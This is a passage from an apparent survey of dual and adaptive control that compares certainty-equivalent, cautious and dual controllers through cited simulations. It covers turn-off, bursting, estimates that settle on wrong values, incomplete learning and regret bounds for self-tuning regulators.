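Prescott's *The Multi-Period Control Problem Under Uncertainty* (1972) analysed a regression model with an unknown slope and found that experimentation becomes important when uncertainty about the slope is large. MacRae compared her first actions with his numerical solution for four periods. In this part of the comparison, the target, prior variance and noise variance are all 1.

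| Prior mean of the slope | Cautious | MacRae's approximation | Prescott's numerical solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

All three agree when the prior mean is three standard deviations from zero. When the prior mean is zero, only Prescott's solution includes an experiment: with a target of 4, its first action is 2.00, while the other two stay at zero. MacRae's plan keeps the estimate at zero in every future period, so it never uses the slope, and information about the slope has no value under it. Bar-Shalom and Tse's method lets the estimate change after an observation, which is why it could probe in their case IV.

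### Ten periods and a distant target

A two-period problem gives a controller little time to use what it learns. Norman (1976), in *First Order Dual Control*, simulated ten periods with a simplified version of the Bar-Shalom–Tse controller, designed for large econometric models. The system had three unknown coefficients, and the controllers began with five observations. The target was zero for nine periods and jumped to a new value in the tenth. These are the mean costs over 100 runs.

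| Final target | Certainty equivalence | Caution | Dual control | Coefficients known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.4 | 9.7 | 10.5 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 32.0 | 46.5 | 18.7 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 1,726 | 3,512 | 163 | 54 |
| 1,000 | 161,511 | 83,697 | 5,963 | 4,947 |

The certainty-equivalent and cautious controllers learn only as a side effect of acting, and the first nine periods give them almost no reason to act. In the tenth period they need a large action, so even a small error in the estimated gain produces a large miss. The dual controller uses the earlier periods to improve its estimates. At the largest target, its mean cost is 21 percent above the cost with known coefficients, while the mean cost under certainty equivalence is 33 times the cost with known coefficients.

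The cautious controller did worse than the certainty-equivalent one at targets of 10 and 100. Norman traced this to accidental learning. At a target of 100, the certainty-equivalent controller had both more informative data before the final decision and a lower cost in 70 of the 100 runs, while the reverse was true in only 7.

A second experiment kept the target at 10 and set all three coefficients to 1, so that the state carried over fully from one period to the next. The cautious controller's mean cost was 15.1, against 19.0 for dual control and 72.1 for certainty equivalence. Norman repeated the comparison between caution and dual control twice, and the pooled means were 15.9 for caution and 20.5 for dual control. Seven of the 100 certainty-equivalence runs accounted for about five sixths of that method's mean, and one of them had a cost of 3,240.

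One run shows how dual control lost to cautious control. The initial estimate of the gain was 0.157, although the true value was 1. The cautious controller began with an action of −0.98. The dual controller calculated that it needed a strong experiment and chose −8.1, which moved the state to −8.4 instead of the roughly −1 that its estimate implied. It then had to correct the state, and its total cost was 47.7, compared with 12.4 for the cautious controller. A controller can badly misjudge the cost of an experiment when it calculates that cost from a poor estimate. When Norman raised the final target to 1,000 in the same system, information became valuable enough to outweigh such mistakes, and the cost was 2,737 for dual control and 10,225 for cautious control.

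### Self-tuning regulators

Factories mostly need to hold a quantity steady for months or years, so a controller has plenty of time to recover from a poor start. Åström and Wittenmark (1973), in *On Self-Tuning Regulators*, analysed a certainty-equivalent controller for this task. At every sampling time, it fits a model to the data by least squares, then computes the action that would minimize the output's variance if the fitted model were correct.

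The least-squares estimates can be biased, but Åström and Wittenmark proved that if they converge, the controller becomes the one that an engineer would have designed with full knowledge of the system. They called this "somewhat surprising". A small example shows how it can happen. Suppose the output follows

yₜ₊₁ = 0.9yₜ + uₜ + eₜ₊₁ − 0.5eₜ,

where e is noise with variance 1, and the regulator knows that the coefficient on u is 1. It fits the simpler model yₜ₊₁ = syₜ + uₜ and applies u = −sy.

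The noise eₜ is part of yₜ and also lowers yₜ₊₁, so least squares attributes some of its effect to s, and the estimate converges to 0.4 instead of 0.9. This bias compensates for the link between successive errors, which the model leaves out. With u = −0.4y, the output becomes exactly eₜ₊₁, and no controller can achieve a lower variance. A regulator that used the true coefficient, 0.9, and ignored the link would have an output variance of 1.25.

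Åström and Wittenmark's theorem assumes convergence and does not prove it. Engineers generate self-tuning algorithms by combining a real-time estimator with a control method, an approach that *Self tuning regulators MIT workshop 1975* describes as partly heuristic.

Industry had practical reasons to adopt these regulators. Setting up a conventional regulator meant running experiments on the plant, estimating a model and designing a controller. *Theory and applications of adaptive regulators based on recursive parameter estimation* (Åström, Borisson and colleagues, 1975) says that a self-tuning regulator could replace this time-consuming process and also follow slow changes in the plant. It ran on a small process computer, and Åström says in *Travels in Process Reality* that the program was 35 lines of FORTRAN.

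Paper machines were good candidates for self-tuning regulators. *Papermaking Adaptive Control* explains that a machine's response changes with the properties of the pulp and the grade of paper, so a regulator tuned for one grade will not be optimal for another. Lower variance also saves energy and raw materials. Suppose a mill may exceed a moisture limit of 9 percent only 5 percent of the time. If moisture has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the mill has to aim for 8.2 percent. Halving the standard deviation lets it aim for 8.6 percent and do less drying. Borisson and Wittenmark controlled moisture on a real paper machine with a self-tuning regulator and reported very good results at start-up and in steady operation.

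### Controllers that switch themselves off

The cautious policy has a problem when the system changes over time. Engineers call the system x′ = x + bu + e an integrator because its state accumulates the effects of actions and noise. If the target is zero and the noise variance is 1, the cautious action is −b̂x/(b̂² + P). As uncertainty about the gain grows, the action becomes smaller, so the next observation provides less information about the gain and uncertainty can grow further. Engineers call this turn-off, and it is the subject of Wittenmark's 1971 report, *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*.

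This must happen when changes in the gain add more variance than an observation removes. An observation reduces the variance P by P²u²/(1 + Pu²), which for the cautious action is always less than b̂²x². If the estimated gain is 0.2 and the state is 1 away from its target, one observation reduces the variance by less than 0.04, however large the variance is. If changes in the gain add 0.05 to the variance in every period, uncertainty keeps growing. The action shrinks from 0.45 at P = 0.4 to 0.19 at P = 1 and 0.05 at P = 4. Meanwhile, noise accumulates in the state, and full control returns only after the state has moved far from its target.

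In *Turn-off Reduction for the Cautious Regulator*, Sternby (1978) found that the cautious regulator seemed to work well in many cases but considered turn-off a serious drawback. Ritschel recommends the cautious regulator for constant or nearly constant parameters and considers it unsuitable for time-varying systems in general.

Wittenmark's 2002 survey describes a common remedy, which is to add a term to the cautious controller's loss that depends on how accurate the estimates will be after the action. In the steering problem with m = 0.1 and P = y∗ = 1, the cautious action is 0.10. Adding twice the next variance to the loss raises the action to 0.72. This takes very little computation, but the designer has to choose the weight, and with a fixed weight the loss favors informative actions even when the information has no further use.

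Klenske and Hennig measured how much this matters by comparing the mean costs of two controllers over 50 simulated runs. One added a bonus for reducing uncertainty to certainty equivalence, and the other was a modern version of the Bar-Shalom–Tse controller.

| Task | Parameters known | Certainty equivalence | Certainty equivalence with bonus | Approximate dual control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar system, two periods | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
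| Cart with a period when its position does not matter | 1.75 | 2.49 | 2.64 | 1.96 |
| Cart whose route depends on only one of two unknown forces | 7.15 | 15.72 | 20.88 | 14.33 |
| Cart with parameters that the controller believes are drifting | 0.66 | 1.76 | 84.91 | 1.62 |

In the second task, the dual controller waited to experiment until the cart's position did not matter, while the controller with the bonus experimented from the start, when deviations were heavily penalized. In the third, the bonus led it to investigate both forces, although the cart's route passed through only one of them. In the last task, the assumed drift made old knowledge uncertain again, and the controller with the bonus kept leaving its target to relearn a parameter. Its average cost was 48 times that of certainty equivalence. The dual controller had the lowest cost of the three in every task, but its advantage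 over certainty equivalence in the last two was only about 8 or 9 percent.

### Bursts after a quiet period

Self-tuning regulators have a different weakness, which is that they can lose information while the process runs quietly. To follow a changing process, they usually multiply the weight of every past observation by a forgetting factor at each new sample. When the process is quiet, new observations contain little information to replace what is lost. With a forgetting factor of 0.98, observations from before a quiet period of 200 samples retain only 1.8 percent of their weight by the end of it.

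The estimates can then drift far without any visible effect. A cautious controller would act less as its uncertainty grew, but the self-tuning regulator still uses its estimates as if they were exact. When a disturbance arrives, it may respond with large, badly chosen actions. These produce informative data, the estimates recover, and the process settles again. Karny (1982), in *Identification with Interruptions as an Anti-Bursting Device*, compared this "bursting" to a regulator's behaviour at start-up with bad prior information. His remedy was to pause updating the estimates when the data were uninformative, so that the regulator did not discard good information needlessly.

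Bursts can occur even without random noise. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, considers a system with a constant disturbance a that the regulator's model omits:

yₜ₊₁ = θ₀yₜ + a + uₜ.

If the regulator applies u = −θ̂y, the output follows yₜ₊₁ = −ky + a, where k = θ̂ − θ₀ is the error in the estimate. Suppose a = 1. With a correct estimate, the output stays at 1. The estimator responds to this persistent deviation by raising θ̂. At k = 0.9 the output settles at 0.53, so the regulator appears to work better than it would with the correct estimate. But once k passes 1, the output goes into a burst of oscillations with growing amplitude. These oscillations lead the estimator to lower θ̂ again, the output calms down, and the cycle repeats.

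### From the integrator to a wood-chip refiner

Åström and Helmersson (1986), in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain*, solved the Bellman equation numerically for an integrator with a constant gain, which let them compare dual control with certainty equivalence and cautious control. The problem is small enough to solve with a table. Its variables are the state x, the gain estimate b̂ and the estimate's variance P, but changing the units of the action multiplies b̂ and √P by the same factor, so the table needs only x and the ratio b̂/√P. With 100 grid points for each, it has 10,000 entries instead of the million that three variables would require.

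A gain that varies over time makes the problem harder, because the controller can never finish learning it. *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (Cervin, 1998) approximated the cost-to-go for this case with a small neural network. The method alternates between estimating the current policy's cost and improving the policy. The controller performed much better than both certainty-equivalence and cautious controllers.

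Other researchers worked on models of real machines. *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement* (Bar-Shalom, 1985) includes studies of dual controllers for aircraft flutter, helicopter vibration and an interceptor that has to tell its target from a decoy. The interceptor's path affects how well its sensors can distinguish the two, and simulations showed that the method was effective. *Dual control and prevention of the turn-off phenomenon* (Mookerjee, Bar-Shalom and Molusis, 1985) compares a cautious and a dual controller on a model of helicopter vibration.

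One dual controller reached a factory, where it controlled the motor load of a chip refiner. This machine grinds wood into pulp between two plates, and the operator adjusts the motor's load by changing the gap between them. Narrowing the gap normally increases the load, but reduces it if the pad of pulp between the plates collapses. Allison explains in *Dual adaptive control of chip refiner motor load* that an ordinary controller may then make the collapse worse and cause the plates to clash, because it responds to the falling load by narrowing the gap, which reduces the load further.

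This is a practical version of Bar-Shalom and Tse's case IV. When the gain may have changed sign, its estimate can be near zero. A certainty-equivalence controller then divides by a very small number, while a cautious controller stops acting just when information about the sign is most needed. *Wood Chip Refiner Control* (Dumont and Åström, 1988) emphasised that the loss function must reflect the refiner's peculiarities and proposed two non-quadratic losses. These gave superior performance in simulations even though the controller looked only one step ahead. *Dual adaptive control of chip refiner motor load: Industrial results* (Allison, Ciarniello and colleagues, 1995) then reported a successful application to an industrial refiner.

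### Predictive control and safe probing

Many modern dual controllers build on model predictive control, in which the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. Replanning alone gives no weight to the information an action would yield, so designers have added that weight in several ways.

In *Revisiting Dynamic Programming for Exploration* (2025), Wang, Colin and colleagues planned with the exact two-period solution and recalculated it at every step. Their problem is equivalent to the benchmark with the loss (u − θ)², apart from the sign of u and a term that no action can change. Over ten periods, the method gave encouraging results against five others, including certainty equivalence and several ways of adding random or deliberate exploration. But Wang, Colin and colleagues warn that no approximate method is guaranteed to beat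 the others consistently over long horizons.

The short horizon is a limitation. In the benchmark with m = 0 and P = 1, a two-period planner never probes, because the lower loss in one later period would not offset the loss from probing. With nine later periods, however, a single probe of 1.41 would add 2 to the current loss and reduce the expected later loss from 9 to 3 or less.

Other methods reward information directly. In *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Palafox, Li and colleagues (2026) derived a reward that does not depend on the type of model or the method for updating beliefs, and proved that mutual information, the usual choice, is a special case. In y = θu + e, the mutual information between the parameter and the next observation is ½ log(1 + Pu²). This depends on the variance P and the action u but not on the target, so it measures how much the controller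 learns but not whether that knowledge will improve control.

Probing can also be dangerous, since a drone that tests how strongly it responds to a command may hit a wall. *Dual MPC for quasi-Linear Parameter Varying systems* (2026) addresses this by separating control from exploration. The controller first plans how to reach its target and surrounds the plan with a "tube", a sequence of regions in which the state should stay. It then solves a second problem to find the most informative inputs that keep the predicted state inside the tube. If the perturbations stay below a set size, the main planning problem will still have a solution at the next step.

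The designer can choose among several measures of information for the second problem, including the predicted variance of the estimates. With one unknown parameter, as in y = θu + e, the largest permitted action is best by all the usual measures. When there are several parameters, different measures can lead the controller to learn different parameters first, and the best choice depends on what the controller will have to do later.

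Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, added a limit on the mission's total predicted cost. Their system, Dual-gatekeeper, repeatedly generates pairs of plans, one that gathers information and one that continues the mission without exploring. It discards pairs that fail a safety check, then those that would exceed the cost limit. If any remain, it carries out the informative plan with the largest predicted reduction in uncertainty. Otherwise it continues with the safe plan it had already committed to.

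The method represents uncertainty as a range of possible values instead of a probability distribution. For example, if y = θu + e and the noise e stays within ±0.1, an observation with u = 1 locates θ to within 0.1, and one with u = 2 to within 0.05. A narrower range lets the planner use smaller safety margins, which can shorten the rest of the mission. Naveed and colleagues applied the method to a quadrotor with unknown air resistance and a racing car with unknown tyre friction. The safety guarantee for the quadrotor covers every value in the range, while the guarantee for the car is probabilistic and relies on sampled values.

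Naveed and colleagues criticise weighted bonuses because these can keep rewarding exploration after it has stopped improving the mission. Dual-gatekeeper's budget limits the cost of such exploration, but within that budget the method still ranks plans by how much they reduce uncertainty, whereas a Bayes-optimal controller would rank them by expected total cost.

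## Estimates that settle on a wrong value, 1974 to 2026

A controller that never experiments still collects data every time it acts. If its estimates converged to the true parameter values as data accumulated, a property statisticians call consistency, estimating first would do only temporary harm. Since the 1970s, researchers in several fields have asked when the certainty-equivalent and cautious policies produce consistent estimates.

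### The right action from wrong estimates

Taylor and Anderson (1976), in *Some Experimental Results on the Statistical Properties of Least Squares Estimates*, simulated certainty-equivalent control of a linear model with two unknown parameters. The control rule and one combination of the two estimates converged to their correct values. The simulations did not confirm that the individual estimates were consistent. If they converged at all, they converged extremely slowly, at a rate on the order of 1/log t after t periods.

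A controller can choose the right action even when its estimates are wrong. Suppose y = α + βx + e, where α and β are both 1, e has mean zero, and the target for y is 3, so the right action is x = 2. A controller with the estimates a = 2 for α and b = 0.5 for β also chooses 2, because (3 − 2)/0.5 = 2. Its predicted outcome of 3 matches the average outcome, so the data give no reason to revise the estimates. The same is true of a = −1 and b = 2, which also satisfy a + 2b = 3.

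Sternby (1978), in *Certainty Equivalence and An Identification Problem from Econometry*, analysed Taylor and Anderson's model using differential equations for the average movement of the estimates. He found a line of possible resting points that includes the true values. The action converges to the right value and the estimated slope has the right sign, but the average movement does not push the estimates along the line, so he concluded that the slope estimate would not converge to the true slope.

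That conclusion may be too strong, because the action never stays exactly at 2. In the example, with a noise variance of 1, its squared deviation from 2 in period t averages about 1/t. The information about the slope is the sum of these squares, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows like log t. The sum is about 7.5 after 1,000 periods and 14.4 after a million, so a thousand times as much data only about doubles the precision of the slope estimate. This logarithmic rate matches the one that Taylor and Anderson suggested.

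The wrong estimates do no damage while the target remains at 3. If the target rises to 5, the controller that estimates a = 2 and b = 0.5 chooses 6 and gets 7 on average. One of Sternby's remedies is to change the target often, which varies the action enough to estimate a and b separately.

In *Methods of Efficient Parameter Estimation in Control Problems*, Taylor (1976) examined a model in which the controller chooses two inputs without knowing the effect of either. Under the cautious policy, the controller tends to choose combinations of inputs whose joint effect it already knows well, so it learns little about their separate effects. Taylor's remedy was to alternate between the inputs, using one at a time.

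| Period | Squared miss, cautious policy | Variance of first estimate | Squared miss, alternating inputs | Variance of first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0119 | 3.97 | 0.0999 | 0.132 |
| 100 | 0.0059 | 3.86 | 0.0114 | 0.0127 |
| 3,000 | 0.0004 | 3.76 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 |

After 3,000 periods, the cautious policy hits the target almost perfectly, but its estimate of the first parameter is hardly better than it was after ten. Alternating the inputs solves this problem but doubles the squared distance from the target in the long run. Taylor also tested a certainty-equivalent rule, which gave almost the same results as the cautious policy.

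Praly, Lin and Kumar (1989) describe a similar result in control engineering, which Becker, Kumar and Wei proved in 1985. The estimates of one adaptive regulator converge to a random multiple of the true parameters, while the regulator itself converges to the correct one. For example, in the system x′ = ax + bu + e with a target of zero, the certainty-equivalent action is −(â/b̂)x, which stays the same if both estimates double.

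### When the action is wrong too

*Iterated least squares in multiperiod control* (Lai and Robbins, 1982) gave an example in which the action is also wrong. According to *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017), the example disproved a conjecture by Anderson and Taylor by showing that the actions can converge to the edge of the permitted range.

For instance, suppose that y = x + e, the target is 5, and the action must lie between 1 and 10, so the correct action is 5. The controller tries 1 and then 2, and observes 1.5 and 0.5. The fitted line, 2.5 − x, reaches the target at −2.5, so the controller chooses the nearest permitted action, which is 1. As it takes more readings there, their average approaches 1 and the fitted slope approaches −0.5. Unless the average reading at 1 falls below 0.5 at some point, the controller stays at 1 and never repeats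 the misleading reading at 2.

According to Keskin and Zeevi, Borkar and Varaiya (1979) showed that an adaptive controller may also fail to identify the parameter of a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with certain probabilities. Suppose a machine breaks down on 10 percent of days under light use. Under heavy use, it still breaks down on 10 percent of days if it is robust, but on 50 percent if it is fragile. An operator who wrongly estimates that the machine is fragile will use it lightly. She will then see about the 10 percent breakdown rate she expects, so she will never discover her mistake.

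### How the data dry up

Keskin and Zeevi showed that removing the limits on the permitted range does not solve the problem. In their model, y = θx + e, choosing the action x = 0 gives no information about θ. One of their applications is a physician who knows how patients respond to the standard dose but not how the response changes as she moves away from it. If x is the difference from the standard dose, she learns nothing about θ by prescribing the standard dose.

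In Keskin and Zeevi's main example, the true θ is 2.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 3, and the best action for a known θ is θ − 1. The controller starts with an action of 1 and then chooses θ̂ − 1, where θ̂ is the least-squares estimate. If θ̂ reaches 1, the action is zero, the next reading contains only noise, and the estimate stays the same. In about 20 percent of 2,000 simulated runs, the estimate settled at 1. When Keskin and Zeevi extended the runs from 10,000 to 30,000 periods, the same 20 percent were still at 1.

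Once the estimate is close to 1, it tends to move closer, so it does not have to hit 1 exactly to settle there. Let J be the sum of all squared actions so far, a measure of the accumulated information. Suppose J = 10 and θ̂ = 1.1, so the action is 0.1. The next reading moves the estimate towards the truth by 0.0014 on average, but noise typically moves it up or down by 0.03. Since the action is θ̂ − 1, the noise raises or lowers the action by about 30 percent.

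Such changes shrink the action over time even though each is equally likely to raise or lower it. A 30 percent rise followed by a 30 percent fall, for example, leaves 91 percent of the original action. The typical decline is about 5 percent per period. If the action declined by exactly that much every period, this action and all later ones would add a total of only 0.1 to J. The information would stop growing long before the estimate could recover.

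Keskin and Zeevi proved that, in the long run, either J grows without bound and the estimate converges to the true θ, or J stays finite and the estimate converges to 1. The second outcome has a positive probability for every true θ other than 1. In runs where the estimate gets close to 2.5, the action is about 1.5 and adds about 2.25 to J in every period, so learning continues.

The problem disappears if known bounds on θ exclude the uninformative estimate. If θ were known to be at least 1.5, the controller would never choose an action below 0.5, and every period would add at least 0.25 to J. Similarly, in the steering problem with a nonzero target, the certainty-equivalent action y∗/θ̂ is never zero. Taylor proved that the estimate in that problem converges to the true value with probability one, although the policy can perform very badly at first.

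Estimates can still settle on a wrong value when the parameter changes over time. When Keskin and Zeevi let θ move slowly back and forth between 2.5 and 4.5, 20 percent of the estimates settled at 1. When θ followed a random walk, about 45 percent did. The controller tracked θ in more than 96 percent of runs only when θ moved steadily away from 1, because the actions then became larger and more informative.

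### Forgetting as a remedy

The usual remedy is forced exploration, in which the controller sometimes departs from the action that looks best, either at random or on a schedule. Keskin and Zeevi proposed an alternative that always uses the certainty-equivalent action but limits the controller's memory. The controller keeps the same action x for at least

ν log t/x²

periods, where t is the date at which it stops and ν is a constant that the designer chooses. It then calculates a new estimate from those readings alone. A weaker action requires a longer wait, so every new estimate uses enough information. With ν = 250, an estimate made at t = 1,000 has a standard error of at most 0.07, whatever the action was.

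Keskin and Zeevi proved that this method gives accurate estimates in the long run when θ is constant. In their simulations of the main example, more than 95 percent of the estimates came within 5 percent of the true θ. But these runs began with 200 readings at an action of 1, whereas the ordinary controller began with only one reading. After 200 readings, an estimate of 1 is seven standard errors below the true θ, so the ordinary controller would almost certainly have avoided that estimate too. The simulations therefore do not show how much of the improvement came from limiting the memory.

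If the controller reached an action of 0.1 with ν = 250, it would keep using that action for more than 300,000 periods. A few deliberate readings at a larger action would provide the same information much sooner.

### Two unknown parameters

With one unknown parameter, most runs reached the true value because the correct action was informative by itself. When the intercept and slope are both unknown, repeating one action reveals only the average outcome at that action, and estimating the slope requires trying different actions. In Keskin and Zeevi's simulation of a seller who knew neither, many of the prices settled away from the best price of 1.1. Keskin and Zeevi left the general analysis to later research.

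In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) analyzed a Bayesian decision-maker whose action is a smooth function of her belief. They assume normal noise, a normal prior and a bounded range of actions. Their main condition is that her next action responds to changes in her belief that alter the estimated slope but not the outcome predicted at her current action. Under these conditions, for almost every true parameter value, her slope estimate converges to a wrong value with probability one.

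In one of their examples, a firm chooses how much campaign effort x to shift and receives y − x²/2, where the average of y is linear in x with slope β. If the firm knew β, it would choose x = β, so the certainty-equivalent and cautious policies both set x to its estimate b. Suppose the true intercept and slope are both 1, but the firm estimates them as 1.25 and 0.5. It chooses x = 0.5 and expects y to average 1.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5. The true average is also 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the firm can't detect its error from the data, though it earns 0.125 less per period than it would with the best action.

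The mechanism resembles the one in Keskin and Zeevi's example. Here, the gap between the firm's next action and the average of its past actions shrinks. A small gap provides little information about the slope, so the estimate barely changes and the next gap is also small.

The theorem does not determine how large the final error will be, so a firm that ends with a slope estimate of 0.99 counts as a failure just as one that ends with 0.5 does. It also does not cover rules that set the predicted outcome equal to a target, such as Taylor and Anderson's. Kaji and colleagues note that learning the true parameters can be likely under such rules, which supports the possibility of slow convergence that Taylor and Anderson left open.

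### An experiment that caution rules out

Averaging over the parameters can also create a trap. In *Learning by Doing and the Value of Optimal Experimentation* (1996), Wieland considered a decision-maker who chooses x to bring y = α + βx + e close to zero. She knows that (α, β) is either (4, −1) or (−1, 1). The right choice of x is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second.

If p is the probability of the first case, the cautious action is 1 + 3p, which is 2.5 at even odds. With that action, both hypotheses predict an average outcome of 1.5, so the reading leaves her at even odds and she chooses 2.5 again. Excluding noise, her loss is 1.5² = 2.25 in every period, although choosing 4 in the first case or 1 in the second would reduce it to zero.

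Moving away from 2.5 by a small amount d adds d² to the expected loss now. It also separates the two predictions by 2d, and the resulting information lowers the expected loss in every later period by about 2.25d². With Wieland's discount factor of 0.75, all later periods together count as much as three current ones, so the total reduction in later loss is at least 6.75 times the loss added now. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore avoids 2.5, and its action jumps as p passes 0.5.

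At p = 0.4, the average intercept is 1 and the average slope is 0.2, so the certainty-equivalent policy chooses −5 and does not settle at 2.5. The two hypotheses predict outcomes of 9 and −6 for that action, so a single reading shows which one is true. But the expected loss in that period is 54, compared with 2.16 for the cautious action. At exactly even odds, the average slope is zero and the certainty-equivalent action is undefined.

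Wieland then let both parameters take any value. The true intercept and slope were 4 and −1, and the decision-maker's initial estimates were 3 and −2, with variances of 5 and 4. Wieland described the standard approach as treating estimates as certain, but the "passive" policy he simulated is the cautious one. In one run, it kept the action near 1.4 for almost 40 periods, although the right action was 4. The outcome missed its target by about 2.6. The estimated slope was close to zero, so the decision-maker saw little reason to expect a different action to help. After a few informative actions, she quickly reached the right one.

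Wieland repeated the simulation 1,000 times and counted the runs in which the action still differed from the right action by more than 1. In some versions, he added a penalty proportional to the squared action.

| Policy | Cost of squared action | Still wrong after 20 periods | After 40 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 11% | 2.3% |
| Bayes-optimal, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
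| Cautious | 0.3 | 38% | 25.4% |
| Bayes-optimal, discount factor 0.75 | 0.3 | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Cautious | 0.5 | 43.7% | 33.1% |

Most of the large errors under the cautious policy disappeared by period 40 when there was no extra cost, but many persisted when there was, because a costly action can look unattractive at more combinations of wrong estimates. Even the temporary errors increased the loss. With a discount factor of 0.95 and no extra cost, the Bayes-optimal policy reduced the average total loss by 31 percent, from 63.2 to 43.7.

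That figure comes from one prior and one pair of true parameters, so it is not an average over the prior. Wieland reports that the broad pattern held for a large range of reasonable values. He found much more experimentation than Prescott had found with a single unknown slope. He attributed the difference to the many wrong beliefs at which a cautious decision-maker can get stuck when there are two unknowns.

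Certainty equivalence would be less likely to get stuck in this problem. Wieland notes that the action under certainty equivalence converges to the right one, as Taylor and Anderson had found, but varies much more in the early periods than under either policy he simulated.

### When it is optimal to stop learning

Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that, in bandit problems with discounting, even a Bayes-optimal decision-maker has a positive probability of permanently abandoning the best option. He called this result incomplete learning.

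The untried option from the earlier bandit example shows why. Its success rate is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.2, and the familiar option always yields 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal decision-maker tries the new option and at first gives up once failures outnumber successes by two. After several successes, she tolerates a slightly larger margin. If the true success rate is 0.7, she still has about a 17 percent chance of abandoning the better option forever. After two initial failures, for example, she sees only a 12 percent chance that the new option is better, and she expects to lose more than she would gain from further trials.

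The certainty-equivalent decision-maker never tries the new option, so she misses it every time it is better. Both decision-makers can settle on the familiar option while holding a wrong belief about the new one. But the Bayes-optimal one stops experimenting only when more information is no longer worth the reward given up to get it, while the certainty-equivalent one passes up information even when it is worth that loss.

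In 1984, Andrew McLennan studied incomplete learning by a monopolist who does not know the demand for its product. Wieland's example with two hypotheses is a variation on that problem. Easley and Kiefer considered a much wider class of problems in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (1988). They proved that beliefs converge under general conditions, but not necessarily to the truth. The optimal policy leads to complete learning in only some problems.

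Patience is one reason for the difference. In Wieland's example, an experiment lowers losses only in later periods, so its value falls if the decision-maker discounts those periods more heavily. With a discount factor below about 0.31, a small experiment is no longer worthwhile in the calculation above. Wieland notes that a sufficiently impatient decision-maker may learn slowly or never find the truth.

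A rough calculation for the advertising firm shows where learning stops being worthwhile. Let V be the precision of its slope estimate, and suppose that it considers moving its action by d away from both its usual action and its past average. This costs d²/2 now. The firm expects to lose 1/(2V) per period because of its uncertainty about the slope, and the experiment reduces this by at most d²/(2V²). With a discount factor δ, the experiment can therefore pay for itself only if

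V² < δ/(1 − δ).

A more patient firm learns more before it stops experimenting. Experiments stop being worthwhile when the standard deviation of the slope falls to about 0.48 with δ = 0.95, 0.32 with δ = 0.99, and 0.18 with δ = 0.999.

The same calculation distinguishes the two kinds of failure. With δ = 0.95 and V = 1, a small experiment would save the firm 19 times what it cost, but a certainty-equivalent firm ignores this benefit, and its estimate can settle on a wrong value. With V = 10, the experiment would save only 19 percent of its cost, so the Bayes-optimal firm would not run it either.

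In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) extended their theorem to Bayes-optimal policies. For every discount factor below one, the optimal policy in the advertising problem leads to a wrong slope estimate with probability one. The same is true in their examples of a seller setting a price and a central bank controlling inflation. The decision-maker can work out in advance that the best policy under her prior will never reveal the exact slope, and she still chooses it.

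This is compatible with Wieland's finding that the optimal policy almost eliminated large errors. Wieland counted actions more than 1 away from the correct action, whereas the theorem counts any error in the slope, however small.

Kaji and colleagues also simulated the optimal policy for 1,000 periods. When the true slope was 1 and the firm started with a fairly confident estimate of 0.5, its median final estimate was 0.53. When it started at 1.5, the median was 1.36. These errors are large, but the firm had a discount factor of only 0.6 and an initial precision of 4. By the rough calculation above, a small experiment would have recovered only about 9 percent of its cost, so from the start the firm had little reason to learn.

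The conclusion changes if the decision-maker cares only about her long-run average payoff instead of discounting the future. Kaji and colleagues proved that she can then learn the parameters completely and still achieve the highest possible average. For example, the advertising firm could move its action by d = t^(−1/4) in period t, alternating between up and down. Over 10,000 periods, these experiments would cost about 100 in total, or 0.01 per period, and reduce the standard deviation of the slope to about 0.07. Over a million periods, the cost would fall to 0.001 per period and the standard deviation to about 0.02.

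## How much estimating first loses in the long run, 1986 to 2026

The advertising firm's experiments shrink over time and cost it less each period, but their total cost keeps growing. Since the 1980s, statisticians and control theorists have worked out how slowly such a total can grow, and whether a controller that estimates first can achieve that minimum rate.

Their measure is regret. Let J∗ be the lowest average cost per period that a controller with full knowledge of the system could achieve. The regret over T periods is the actual total cost minus T × J∗.

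Regret is a useful measure for people who distrust priors, because a regret theorem covers every system in some class, or the worst one in it, and nobody has to judge how likely each system is. A worst-case bound also limits regret on systems that a prior would treat as unlikely. The drawback is that the bound must also hold for systems that nobody expects to meet.

### Logarithmic regret in self-tuning regulators

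The earliest of these results for control concern the self-tuning regulator, which only has to keep its output near a target and pays nothing for its actions. Suppose the target is zero and the output follows

yₜ₊₁ = ayₜ + uₜ + wₜ₊₁,

where a is unknown and w is noise with variance σ². A controller that knew a would choose u = −ay and leave only the noise. One that acts on an estimate â leaves an additional error of (a − â)y. Under good control y is about as large as the noise, so after t periods the variance of the estimate is about 1/t and the error adds about σ²/t to the cost. These terms add up to about σ² log T, where log is the natural logarithm. The controller has no need to experiment here, because the noise keeps moving the output and so provides the data.

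Lai and Wei proved a general version in 1987, for an output that depends on its last p values and the last q actions. Singh, Mete and colleagues (2024), in *Finite Time Logarithmic Regret Bounds for Self-Tuning Regulation*, give the result: as T grows, regret divided by log T approaches

σ²(p + q − 1),

which matches the lower bound for this problem. The system has p + q unknown parameters, but the best control law depends only on their ratios, so it has one coefficient fewer. With p = 3 and q = 2, the regret over 10,000 periods is about 37σ², while the noise itself costs 10,000σ².

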